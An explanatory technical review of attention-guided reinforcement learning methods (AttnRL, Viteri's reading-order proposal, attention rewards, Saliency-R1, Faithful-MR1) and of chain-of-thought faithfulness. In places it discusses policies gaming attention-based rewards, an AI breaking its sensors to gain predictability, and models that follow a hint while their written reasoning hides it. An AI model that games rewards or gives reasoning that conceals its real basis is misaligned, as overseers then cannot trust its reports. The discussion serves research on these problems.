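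To check that high-FCI steps matter, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and zeroed its attention to a single step while it solved competition problems. Accuracy fell further when the step was in the top 20% by FCI than when it wasn't. It also fell further when the step came early in the response, so position may explain part of the first result. The intervention is harsh, since disrupting one step anywhere in the response cut accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, from 28.3% to roughly 12% or lower.

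### Step values and problem difficulty

AttnRL turns the endings into advantages in the same way as TreeRL. The value $V_k$ of a stretch of text between branching points is the share of correct answers among the responses that contain it. Its tokens receive

$$\hat A_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k}}\Big[(V_k - V_{\text{prompt}}) + (V_k - V_{\text{parent}})\Big]$$

where $n_k$ is the number of those responses and the parent is the stretch just before. The first difference compares the stretch with the prompt's overall success rate, and the second measures what this stretch added.

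Suppose 12 of 30 responses to a prompt are correct, so the prompt has a value of 0.4. One of the original six responses is wrong and has two branching points. Both new endings from the first point are correct, and so is one of the two from the second. Five responses share the opening and three of them are correct, which gives the opening a value of 0.6 and an advantage of $0.4/\sqrt5 \approx +0.18$. Three responses share the middle stretch and one of them is correct, which gives it an advantage of about −0.19. The final stretch appears only in the original response, so its value is 0 and its advantage is −0.73. GRPO would have given the whole response one negative advantage, whereas this update reinforces the opening and penalizes the final stretch most.

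Attention does not appear in this formula, so a step does not score higher merely because later steps attend to it. But the values are noisy. If the true success rate from some point is 50%, three endings will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time.

Branching is wasted if every response is correct, because all advantages are then zero. When the initial responses to a problem are all correct, the new endings are also all correct 70–80% of the time. Liu and colleagues noticed that problems where this happens tend to have lower average FCI than problems where some new ending fails. AttnRL therefore skips the second round of sampling if a problem's initial responses are all correct and its average FCI is below the overall mean. Liu and colleagues present the link with FCI as an empirical pattern, and it isn't obvious why it should hold.

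For the other problems, AttnRL expands more responses when the problem is harder. The number is $6e^{-z}$, rounded, where $z$ is the share of initial responses that were correct. This gives six if all of them failed, four if half succeeded and two if all succeeded. AttnRL then discards responses with zero advantage and adjusts the number of prompts it samples next:

$$B_{m+1} = \mathrm{Round}\left(0.9\,B_m + 0.1\,\frac{B'}{B''_m}\,B_m\right)$$

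Here $B_m$ is the number of prompts sampled at step $m$, $B'$ is the target size of the training batch, and $B''_m$ is the batch size left after discarding. If the target is 64 and a step samples 100 prompts but keeps a batch of 50, the next step samples 103 prompts.

Sampling in two rounds is slow, so AttnRL generates the new endings for one batch together with the initial responses for the next. The initial responses therefore come from a policy that is one update old.

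### What AttnRL gained

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy. The last two columns are for the smaller model. "Useful tokens" are those with a non-zero advantage.

| Training | Accuracy (1.5B) | Accuracy (7B) | GPU hours | Useful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
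| Starting model | 49.7% | 66.0% | | |
| GRPO | 55.0% | 66.3% | 432 | 656 million |
| TreeRL | 55.1% | 66.9% | 542 | 275 million |
| AttnRL | 57.2% | 68.7% | 501 | 930 million |

(In their text, Liu and colleagues give the smaller model's lead over GRPO and TreeRL as 1.9 and 1.8 points, but their own averages imply 2.2 and 2.1.)

The ablations on the smaller model separate the effect of choosing steps by attention from the effect of branching early, since AttnRL does both. TreeRL's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 55.4% when it branched at the first two steps of each response, and to 56.3% when it used attention to choose the steps. Choosing steps by attention therefore added about 0.9 points beyond branching early. Most of that gain came from AIME24, where attention-based branching scored 3.5 points higher than branching at the first two steps. On AIME25, which has the same number of problems,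 it scored 1.7 points lower. Averaging 32 answers per problem makes each test score more reliable but doesn't account for differences between training runs, and the table has only one score per setting.

Adaptive sampling added the other 0.9 points. The full method dropped to 56.4% without the attention filter and to 56.8% without the adjustment for difficulty. Discarding every problem the model solved in all its initial responses did slightly worse than using the attention filter, since some of those problems still produce failures in the second round.

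AttnRL trained on more than three times as many useful tokens as TreeRL, in less time. Data use also matters for the comparison with GRPO, which can be made to avoid prompts that yield no advantage. DAPO, an earlier method, does this by sampling again until the batch is full of useful prompts. Liu and colleagues describe how their approach differs from DAPO's but did not run GRPO with that sampling, so the 2.2-point lead over GRPO combines the effects of better branching points and better use of data. The two effects are also mixed in the results for the larger model, which GRPO improved by only 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training problems were too easy for that model, in which case filtering out useless prompts may matter more than where AttnRL branches.

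The paper also compares AttnRL with DeepScaleR-Preview, a model of the same size that its developers trained for 1,750 steps with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. DeepScaleR-Preview scored 56.5%, and AttnRL passed it after 500 steps with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. AttnRL's responses were also shorter than TreeRL's. These are gains in accuracy and efficiency, and the experiments did not examine whether the chains of thought were easier to understand or more faithful.

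### A model that chooses its reading order

AttnRL selects among responses that the policy wrote itself. Scott Viteri's *Attention-guided RL for human-like LMs* (2025), a funding proposal on the donation site Manifund, would extend the selection to text that people wrote. Viteri wants a language model to choose the order in which it reads, and hopes this will make its cognition more human.

The method cuts a passage from Wikipedia into pairs of consecutive sentences and treats the first sentence of each pair as a key and the second as a value. The model writes a query sentence, and the software averages the query vectors that the attention layers compute during the writing. It averages the key vectors of each key sentence in the same way. The similarity between the averaged query and each averaged key determines which pair enters the model's context next. Reinforcement learning rewards the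 model for ordering the pairs so that the values are, on average, less surprising given everything it has read so far. Viteri names PPO and GRPO as candidate algorithms, along with expert iteration, which trains a model on its own best attempts.

Take a passage of four sentences:

| Pair | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Nile flows north through Egypt. | It reaches the sea near Alexandria. |
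| B | Alexander the Great founded Alexandria. | The city soon had a famous library. |

Suppose the model writes "Which cities does Egypt have?" with an averaged query vector of (2, 1), and the averaged keys are (1, 0) for pair A and (1, 1) for pair B. The dot products are 2 and 3. A softmax without the usual scaling gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, so the model will probably read B first. Surprise means cross-entropy averaged over a sentence's tokens. Suppose that in the order A, B the values have surprises of 3.0 and 2.0, an average of 2.5. In the order B, A, the library sentence has a surprise of 2.2 and the sentence about the sea 1.6, an average of 1.9. If GRPO compares one rollout in each order, the one that began with B gets an advantage of +1 because its average surprise is lower, and the other gets −1. The update then makes choices like reading B first more likely.

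AttnRL reads attention from finished responses as a detached signal, whereas here the averaged vectors select the text, and training changes how they select it. The dot product of two averages equals the average of the dot products over all pairs of tokens. If one token in a ten-token query matches one token in a ten-token key with a score of 20, and all other pairs score 0, the sentences get a similarity of only 0.2. Ordinary attention would pick out that match. A pretrained model's queries and keys were trained to match individual tokens, so reinforcement learning might have to train them to compare whole sentences almost from scratch.

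### Whether low surprise means good reading

In the example, the model earns more reward for reading the passage backwards. Key B contains the name Alexandria, which makes the end of value A easy to guess, and the reward depends only on how surprising the values are. A policy can therefore gain reward by first reading keys that make other pairs' values easier to guess. This could happen often, because each key follows the previous pair's value in the article and tends to refer back to it.

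If the model could see all the keys from the start and its probabilities were consistent, order would make no difference. The surprise of value A plus that of value B given A would equal the surprise of B plus that of A given B, since both sums are the surprise of the two values together. (If the values differ in length, this holds for the total over all tokens.) Any reward for a good order therefore comes from keys that reveal something early, or from the model's probabilities depending on order in ways they ideally wouldn't. Real models handle text better in some orders than in others, so there may be something useful to learn. But Viteri hopes to improve training, and the best order for predicting text in the context window may not be the best order for training the model's parameters on it.

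Whether the reward favours easy or repetitive text depends on what the model may choose from. A model that has to read every pair in a fixed passage can postpone a hard sentence but not avoid it, while one that can choose freely from a large collection can lower its surprise by rereading the same simple sentence. Rewarding the drop in surprise from earlier reading doesn't fully solve this. A difficult sentence might have a surprise of 4.0 on the first reading and 0.1 on the second, so repeating difficult sentences would earn the largest reward. It would be safer to measure how much the chosen text improves predictions on text the model hasn't read.

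In 2023, a commenter on Viteri's post *Nature < Nurture for AIs* raised a related objection to an earlier idea of his, in which a model would act in ways that made its environment more predictable. The commenter asked why the model would not just break its sensors. Viteri asked in return whether language models learn to do that, and said his argument did not depend on the prediction.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model should influence its own curriculum. Two student projects at Stanford ordered the problems used in reinforcement learning, which is a different task from ordering text to read, and their results conflict. In *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, Fengzhou Li found that fixed schedules helped a half-billion-parameter model while adaptive ones caused forgetting. In *SFT-Estimated Curriculum Learning for Rule-Based RLOO Fine-Tuning*, Vanessa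 Felix found that an order designed by hand led to collapse, while one based on the model's own difficulty with the problems prevented it. The stable version also used gentler updates, so the order may not have been the only cause, and 50 test prompts are too few to read much into small differences.

Viteri's first goal was to find orders that beat a random one. The second was for the model to choose a better order than a more capable model would choose for it without knowing anything about it. He also named three ways the project could fail:

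- Reinforcement learning could be unstable over such long sequences of choices.
- The best order could turn out to be hardly better than a naive one.
- The smallest model able to learn the task could need too much computation for a research project.

The last concern came from Viteri's earlier work, which trained models to put the information they need into their written reasoning. For that work, he needed a model of about 8 billion parameters and spent roughly $30,000. One donor, Austin Chen, gave the new project a small initial grant. As of October 2026, Viteri does not appear to have published any results from it.

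### From reading order to human values

The Manifund proposal also contains an argument about alignment. Viteri sorts people's views of AI by whether they see it as a tool, an alien or a person. People who see it as an alien mind, drawn at random from all possible minds, will expect its values to be just as random, while people who see it as a person will expect an AI with a childhood within the human range to develop values within the human range. On this last view, alignment would resemble good parenting and wouldn't require first working out what humanity would want on ideal reflection. Viteri acknowledges that current training is too alien for this to apply, and wants the project to make training less alien.

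The argument begins with a model that has no influence over what it reads. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, from the Canadian research institute Amii, similarly compares ordinary training to sitting a baby in front of a browser that loads random web pages. The comparison fits a model's initial training on large amounts of text fairly well, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, because there the policy trains on responses it has written. In AttnRL, the policy's attention also affects where new responses begin. If influence over training data makes cognition more human, reasoning models may already show some of the effect, though Liu and colleagues did not look for it.

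Choosing the order of Wikipedia sentences also covers only a small part of what happens in a childhood. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had raised a related objection in the discussion of *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, where Viteri argued that a sufficiently capable AI's training matters more than its architecture. Byrnes argued that children play with other children because they have an innate drive to play, and that a chess program placed in a loving home would spend ten years playing chess against itself. In his view, an AI will have a human-like childhood only if it does the things a child does, and its programmers have to supply the motivation for that. Viteri replied that they could do so with little intervention, by shaping how the AI interacts with its environment. His later proposal does this by giving the AI a motivation to find text predictable. Human curiosity may overlap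 with this motivation, but people also seek out things that surprise them.

The last step of the argument goes from human-like cognition to values within the human range. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri supports this step by arguing that selection should make effective minds converge in their values as well as their concepts, because large achievements require cooperation. He writes that if octopuses had invented transformers, they would have reasonably human values by then. He admits that the argument has a gap, since a civilization devoted to making paperclips might coordinate very well, and he left the link between cooperation and human values for a later post. He also expects most of the selection for kindness to come too late, after AI has become powerful enough to kill people.

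Byrnes objects to this step, arguing that upbringing explains less about people than Viteri needs it to. Byrnes says that twin and adoption studies suggest personality depends substantially on genes and very little on parenting within the normal range, and that some people raised in loving families become sociopaths. Viteri replies that sociopathy tends to disappear to the extent that it damages communication in a group. Even if that is right in the long run, some people are cruel today, and a powerful AI with their values would be dangerous. Keeping a model within the range of human values would rule out some very alien goals, but developers would still need to find out where in that range the model was.

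Both of Viteri's goals for the project concern how well a model learns, so he could meet them without testing the claim about values. To test it, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same text for equally long, one in an order it chose and the other in a random order. They would then compare how the copies treat people, for instance when lying would help them complete a task.

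## Training attention patterns directly

The methods in the last two sections use a model's attention to decide which tokens should get more credit or where to sample new text. Other methods train the attention pattern itself, on the theory that a model will give better answers if it attends to the right parts of its input. These methods need a way to judge which patterns are good. One proposal rewards sharp attention to the prompt's important words, another reinforces whatever pattern accompanied a correct answer, and two more use images on which someone has marked the relevant region.

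### Rewarding coverage and focus

Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity (2025), in *A Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, propose a reward that needs no human feedback because it comes from the model's own attention. Their model has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the response. The decoder's cross-attention weights record how much each response token draws on each prompt token. The reward is

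$$R = \alpha\,\text{coverage} + \beta\,\text{focus} - \gamma\,\text{repetition}$$

with

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|y|\,|I|}\sum_{t}\sum_{j\in I}\bar A_{t,j}, \qquad \text{focus} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\bar A_{t,j}\log\bar A_{t,j}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response, $I$ is the set of important prompt tokens, and $\bar A_{t,j}$ is the attention weight from response token $t$ to prompt token $j$, averaged over the last layer or last few layers. The important tokens are chosen by a simple rule, such as word rarity. Focus is the negative of the average entropy of the attention weights, so it is highest when each response token attends to a single prompt token. The penalty for the third quality, described as coherence in the abstract, only counts repeated word sequences in the response and does not use attention.

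Suppose a prompt has four tokens and a response token gives them weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is about 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Four equal weights would have an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the weights, so it stays at 0.94 whichever token gets the 0.7. Focus on an irrelevant token therefore scores as well as focus on a relevant one, and an attention sink also counts as focus.

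The coverage term is supposed to tell these cases apart, but it doesn't always outweigh the focus term. Kiruluta and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5. If one of the four tokens is important and nothing repeats, the reward is 0.23 when the important token gets the 0.7 weight, −0.37 when another token gets it, and −0.44 when all four weights are equal. Attending mainly to the wrong token therefore gets a higher reward than spreading attention equally, although equal weights give the important token 0.25 instead of 0.1.

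Coverage is also a misleading name, because the formula adds up the weights on all the important tokens. With five important tokens, a response token that gives each of them a weight of 0.2 has a coverage of 0.2, and so does one that puts all its attention on one of them. The entropies are 1.61 and 0, so the rewards are −0.60 and +0.20. For a request with five requirements, the reward is highest if the model attends to only one requirement at every step.

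The signal is detached, so training can change attention only by making responses generated with sharp attention more probable. The policy could therefore learn to use wording that produces sharp attention. Copying words from the prompt probably does this, and the repetition penalty would not penalize a response that quotes the question once. Kiruluta and colleagues warn that the policy may learn "artificially spiky attention patterns" without writing better responses, and suggest a lower limit on entropy.

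They tested the reward on an encoder-decoder model with about 1.3 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. A classifier judged whether responses were on topic, ROUGE-L measured overlap with reference answers, and annotators rated the responses to 300 test prompts from 1 to 5:

| Training | On-topic score | ROUGE-L | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.72 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
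| Reward model from automatic labels | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.5 |
| Attention reward | 0.83 | 0.39 | 3.7 |
| Reward model from 1,000 human-labelled prompts | 0.87 | 0.44 | 4.0 |

The human ratings are the most useful column, since a response that echoes the prompt might do well on the other two. But Kiruluta and colleagues don't name the model, give no uncertainties, and report no scores for a second dataset of 10,000 questions. They say that removing any of the three terms made the results worse, but give no figures. They also didn't train with the repetition penalty alone, so much of the improvement may have come from the one term that ignores attention. Using a thousand human labels gave better results on every measure. These results are weak evidence for the method, and the examples above give some reason to doubt that low entropy is the right thing to reward.

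### Attention as a policy

*Reinforced Attention Learning* treats the attention distribution as a second policy, alongside the one that chooses tokens. An attention pattern counts as good if its rollout earned a high reward, rather than because it matches a pattern specified in advance. To get the distribution, the method takes the averaged last-layer attention, drops the weight each response token gives to itself, and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

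They measure how far attention has moved since sampling with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so a single token can't dominate the loss. With $p^t$ for the current attention of token $t$ and $p^t_{\text{old}}$ for its attention when the policy sampled the rollout, the added loss is

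$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[A_t\,\mathrm{JSD}(p^t, p^t_{\text{old}})\right]$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of the whole rollout. A multiplier sets how much this loss counts beside the GRPO loss.

For example, a token's attention weights over three earlier positions might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at sampling time and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after an update, a divergence of about 0.022. Minimising the loss then moves the weights back towards their sampling-time values if the advantage is +1, but pushes the first weight further below 0.5 if the advantage is −1.

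At the first update on a batch, however, the policy has not changed since it sampled the rollouts, so the two patterns are the same. The paper gives the derivative of the divergence with respect to one current weight:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JSD}}{\partial p_i} = \frac12\ln\frac{2p_i}{p_i+q_i}$$

If $p_i = q_i$, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so every derivative of the attention term is zero, whatever the advantage. The same is true of any smooth divergence, because its slope is zero at its minimum. The term can have an effect only after an ordinary GRPO update on the same batch has changed the attention, and it then reacts to that change.

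This makes the comparison with a policy a loose one. The token update can raise a well-rewarded token's probability above its value at sampling time, but the attention term can at best restore the sampling-time weights of a successful rollout, so it cannot raise the 0.7 to 0.8. The sampler draws one token, which training can then make more likely, whereas the model uses all of its attention weights at once, so there is no drawn position to reinforce. In a failed rollout, the term pushes attention further in whatever direction the GRPO update happened to move it, and that direction may not be useful.

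The number of updates per batch therefore decides whether the method does anything. Li and colleagues report a single pass over 51,200 prompts with eight rollouts each, but not how many updates they made on each batch. With one update, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the method would be identical to GRPO. If they split each batch into four parts and made one update on each, the attention term would act on the last three. The scores do differ from GRPO's, which suggests several updates, though two runs of the same method would also differ somewhat. (The introduction speaks of the divergence from a "reference" policy. A fixed reference copy would make the term active at nearly every update, but the formulas use the old policy.)

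### Scores on images and video

The experiments used Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and video as well as text. It first learned from 165,000 written solutions to questions about images and video, and then went through reinforcement learning with either GRPO or the combined loss. Li and colleagues tested it on eight image benchmarks and seven video benchmarks. The table averages their scores, leaving out MME, an image benchmark whose score is not a percentage:

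| Training | Images (7) | Video (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.0% | 59.0% |
| GRPO | 61.7% | 59.5% |
| GRPO with attention term | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 63.2% | 60.9% |

The attention term beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and on six of the seven video benchmarks. That consistency is better evidence than any single gain. The largest differences were 4.7 points each, on V\*, which asks about small details in large images, and on ChartQA, which asks about charts. (The text of the paper gives these gains as 5.8 and 2.8 points, which doesn't match its own tables.)

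On images, GRPO ended up below the original model, so more than a third of the 3.0-point lead over GRPO comes from avoiding that loss. The tables have no scores from after the supervised stage, so it is unclear whether that stage or GRPO caused the loss. If the attention term helps mainly by keeping attention close to where it was in successful rollouts, a plain penalty on attention drift might work as well. Li and colleagues did not try a version without the advantage. They tried three strengths for the term, spanning a tenfold range, but did not say which one produced the reported scores or how they chose it.

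In an ablation on V\*, the method's lead over GRPO grew from 1.6 to 6.3 points when the limit on visual tokens per image rose from 512 to 2,048. This is consistent with the method helping a model find small details, because the model has more irrelevant material to ignore at higher resolution.

In another ablation, Li and colleagues removed written reasoning from both training stages, so the model answered immediately. It did about as well on video as the version that reasoned, but worse on images. They conclude that the attention term works by itself, since there is little text left for the ordinary update to reinforce. But they did not train a model with GRPO alone and no written reasoning. They also argue that long reasoning can harm perception, so removing it could explain these results even if the attention term had no effect.

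These results are all task scores. Li and colleagues describe them as improved grounding but did not measure whether the trained model attends more to the parts of an image that a question is about. The loss does not favour those parts either. If the model guesses correctly while attending to the background, the update preserves that attention.

### Copying a larger model's attention

Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Li and colleagues also have the student imitate the teacher's attention. The student writes a response, the teacher reads the same response, and the loss is the divergence between their attention patterns at every token:

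$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}(p^t_{\text{student}}, p^t_{\text{teacher}})\right]$$

The formula has no advantage term, so the student moves towards the teacher's pattern whether or not its answer was correct. The student's and teacher's patterns differ from the start, so the gradient isn't zero at the first update. Averaging over the heads of each model's last layer means the models don't need matching heads.

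With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher, ordinary distillation averaged 62.0% on the seven image benchmarks and 59.7% on video. Adding attention distillation raised these averages to 63.6% and 61.1%. This comparison isolates the effect of the attention loss better than the reasoning ablation does, because the rest of the training stayed the same. The image results call for caution, however, because four of the eight scores with attention distillation are identical to those of the model trained without written reasoning, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

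A student wouldn't necessarily benefit from matching a teacher's attention, since the student has its own value vectors and Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitator networks made similar predictions with very different attention. The scores suggest either that the teacher's pattern carries some useful information about which tokens to attend to, or that the extra loss stabilizes training as other regularizers do. Training a student on shuffled teacher attention weights would help distinguish between these explanations.

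### Marking the relevant part of an image

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *Faithful-MR1* use a more direct standard. Each training image has boxes around the parts needed to answer the question. The model cuts the image into patches and turns them into visual tokens, so each box corresponds to a set of tokens.

*Saliency-R1* does not use raw attention weights. It estimates how much each visual token $p$ contributes to the score of a generated token by adding up its direct effect in every layer $l$ and head $j$:

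$$c_p = \sum_{l}\sum_{j}\alpha^{l}_{j,p}\,W^{l}_{O,j}\,W^{l}_{V,j}\,h^{l-1}_p\,E_u$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $h$ is the hidden state at the visual token, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $E_u$ converts the result into scores for possible next tokens. If a patch has a weight of 0.6 and its transformed value gives the generated token a score of 0.5, the patch contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A patch with a weight of 0.2 and a score of 5 contributes 1.0. The estimate includes the value vectors but leaves out effects that pass through other positions or later layers. The method sets negative contributions to zero.

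Gong and colleagues want the image to affect the answer through the written reasoning, so they replace the direct attention weight from an answer token to an image patch with an indirect one. They multiply the answer token's weight on each reasoning token by that reasoning token's weight on the patch, then add up the products. If the answer token gives weights of 0.5 and 0.2 to two reasoning tokens, and these give the patch 0.4 and 0.1, the replacement weight is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22. All these weights come from the same head in the same layer. In a transformer, however, image information has to reach a reasoning token in one layer before it can pass to an answer token in a later one, so the replacement weight is only a rough estimate, and Gong and colleagues call it a heuristic.

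The reward adds three numbers: 1 for a correct answer, 1 for the required format, and the share of the image's total saliency that falls inside the boxes. This share doesn't depend on how much the image influenced the response overall. A response that mostly ignores the image can therefore get a saliency reward close to 1 if the little influence the image has comes from inside the boxes, although Gong and colleagues expect such a response to score low. A response with a wrong answer can also receive the saliency reward. As with Kiruluta and colleagues' reward, the signal is detached.

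*Faithful-MR1*, by contrast, first trains attention through a gradient. Before the model reasons, it processes an instruction to gather the relevant visual evidence into a special focus token. A supervised loss then acts on $s$, the share of that token's attention that falls on the boxed patches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focus}} = -0.8\ln s - 0.2\ln(1-s)$$

The loss is lowest at $s = 0.8$, where it is 0.50. It rises to 1.03 at $s = 0.3$ and to 0.64 at $s = 0.95$, so the model doesn't learn to ignore everything outside the boxes. Training averages this loss over heads in the last four layers and adds it to the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.

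The second stage uses reinforcement learning and the attention bonus described earlier. To find the tokens that depend on the image, *Faithful-MR1* runs each response through the model twice, once with the original image and once with the boxed regions masked. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change a lot count as dependent on the image. A correct response earns the bonus if these tokens' average attention to the image is more than twice that of the other tokens. For example, averages of 0.12 and 0.05 give a ratio of 2.4, which qualifies.

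Training computes a separate advantage for the bonus, multiplies it by 0.3 for the larger model, and adds it to the usual advantage. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct and one of those two earns the bonus. Its advantage rises from +1 to +1.52, while the other correct rollout's falls from +1 to +0.83, which is still positive. The advantages of the two wrong rollouts fall from −1 to −1.17.

This reward is less specific than the first stage because it counts attention to the whole image, not only to the boxes. The policy can also reach the threshold by reducing the other tokens' attention to the image. If the tokens for which the image matters average 0.08 and the others average 0.05, the ratio is 1.6. If the others drop to 0.03, the ratio rises to 2.7 even though the first group's attention hasn't increased.

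Both methods depend on good boxes. *Saliency-R1* takes 8,080 questions with boxes from an existing dataset. For *Faithful-MR1*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash drew the boxes from the image, the question and the right answer. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids boxes by giving the correct answer to a frozen copy of the policy and recording where it attends in the image. It uses the agreement between this pattern and each rollout token's attention to divide credit, but doesn't train the model to match the pattern. The quality of the pattern therefore depends on the model's own attention.

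### What the extra rewards added

For *Saliency-R1*, the fairest comparison is with the same training minus the saliency reward. These are average scores over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, computed from the paper's full results:

| Rewards | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 67.1 |
| Accuracy, format and saliency | 68.6 |
| Accuracy, format and plain attention in the boxes | 67.8 |
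| Accuracy, format and the reasoning tokens' own saliency | 66.6 |
| Saliency alone | 68.0 |

The saliency reward added 1.5 points. About half of that gain came from SalBench, a benchmark where the model has to spot the odd one out in an image. The score there rose from 56.5 to 63.7. Including the value vectors seems to have helped, since plain attention added only 0.7 points. But one variant of the saliency reward did worse than no saliency reward, and all these scores come from single runs.

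In the last row, training without checking answers surprisingly did slightly better than training with answer checking. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that attending to the right place tends to produce the right answer. It may also mean that checking answers did little to improve this model on these benchmarks, which mostly test perception.

*Faithful-MR1* compares its stages on the 7-billion-parameter model over seven benchmarks, five of them mathematical. GRPO alone averaged 47.9%. Supervised training on the same examples without the focus token raised this to 48.6%, adding the focus token and its loss raised it to 49.2%, and adding the attention bonus raised it to 51.3%. The bonus therefore contributed more than training the attention weights directly. VPPO, an existing method that gives more weight to image-dependent tokens without rewarding attention, reached 49.5% on the same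 data, but it did not include the first stage, so the comparison with the full method is not quite even.

On a smaller model, the developers varied the strength of each attention term and measured how consistently the model answered ten visual variants of the same problem. Both terms helped at a strength of 0.1. At the highest strengths, 0.3 for the focus loss and 1 for the bonus, the model was less consistent than without the term. The developers then used the best settings in their main results for that model, which include the same benchmark, so the model's scores on that benchmark may be slightly too high.

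### Tests beyond the trained map

Rewarding saliency inside a box should raise it there. Gong and colleagues report that, on held-out questions, the share of saliency inside the box rose from 19.3% in the original model to 30.1%, and the most salient point fell inside the box 38.6% of the time, up from 24.5%. Ordinary training without the saliency reward raised the share to 25.3%, which accounts for more than half of the increase. The share is the reward itself, and the other measure comes from the same saliency map, so these figures show that training changed the map as intended. However, the map may have become a worse guide to what the model uses.

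They checked the map against the model's behaviour, but only on an untrained 3-billion-parameter model. They removed the most salient pixels of an image and measured how probable the model still found its original caption, on a scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the full one. Removing the 5% of pixels that the map ranked highest lowered the score to 71, compared with 84 for the 5% ranked highest by raw attention. The map was therefore a fairly good guide to the pixels the model relied on before training. Repeating the test on the trained model would show whether this is still true after training.

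One test in the supplement to *Saliency-R1* goes beyond the map by adding noise either to the boxed part of each image or to the rest, then comparing the trained model's accuracy with the original model's. As printed, the column labels imply that stronger noise in the same region made both models more accurate, so two of the labels are probably swapped. If so, moderate noise in the boxes lowered the trained model's accuracy by 16.4 points and the original model's by 10.0, while the same noise elsewhere lowered them by 8.0 and 6.9. Stronger noise lowered them by 25.5 and 20.3 points inside the boxes, and by 15.4 for both models outside.

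So the trained model seems to rely more on the relevant region. The supplement also claims that the model is less affected by background noise, but its numbers don't support that on either reading of the labels. The comparison leaves out the model trained without the saliency reward, so the added reliance could come from the rest of the training.

Gong and colleagues also had 12 volunteers rate the maps for ten questions. The average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. The volunteers judged whether a map looked coherent and fitted the question and the response, so their ratings measure plausibility in Wiegreffe and Pinter's sense. They couldn't see whether the model had used the highlighted region.

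*Faithful-MR1* tests the written reasoning instead of the attention map. On 788 geometry and other maths problems whose figures contain essential information, Gemini 3 Flash listed the visual facts a solution needs. It then judged which facts each response stated correctly, and which of those the response went on to use. In one typical failure, a model read an angle as 55° and later calculated with 125°. The last column multiplies the two rates:

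| Model | Facts stated | Stated facts used | Facts stated and used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.2% | 63.3% | 41.3% |
| VPPO | 65.1% | 62.9% | 40.9% |
| *Faithful-MR1* | 61.3% | 66.7% | 40.9% |

The share of necessary facts that the trained model both stated and used did not rise, although its developers emphasize the middle column and conclude that the model makes better use of what it sees. It left fewer stated facts unused, but its responses were also shorter, at 325 tokens compared with 401 for the original model. Its accuracy on these problems was 45.1%, compared with 41.9% for VPPO and 26.5% for the original model, but the rates at which it stated and used facts don't explain the improvement. Gemini also drew the training boxes, so it is a less independent judge than a person or another model would be.

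A more direct test would be to hide the boxed region after training, using the masked images from training, and count how often the answer changes, both for *Faithful-MR1* and for a model trained with GRPO alone. If *Faithful-MR1*'s answers changed more often, it would be relying more on the evidence in the boxes, whatever its attention map looked like. The developers used masking to choose which tokens to reward, but did not report it as a test of the finished model.

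## Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem and answers 314. Someone then adds a line to the prompt saying a Stanford professor guessed 341. The model now answers 341, but its chain of thought is almost the same as before and never mentions the professor. Reinforcement learning can make this more common, because a reward for correct answers also reinforces following a hint whenever the hint is right.

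In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) measured how often two models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer to a graduate-level science question. Four other language models judged the reasoning. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 did so in 54.3%. In the other 45.7%, a reader of the second model's reasoning would not have learned why the answer changed. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls the chain of thought "a boon for AI safety researchers", but it can help them only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

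Part of the problem is that a model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning at all. The methods in this section try to increase this dependence, called saliency. Higher saliency does not guarantee faithfulness. A model might settle on 341 because of the professor, put a false carry into its written addition to reach that number, and copy the result into its answer. Changing the written result would change the answer, so the reasoning is salient, but it hides the real reason. Reasoning can also be accurate without being salient. A model that immediately recalls that 7 × 8 is 56 can truthfully write this down, even though it doesn't need the written sentence to answer.

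### Answering from the reasoning alone

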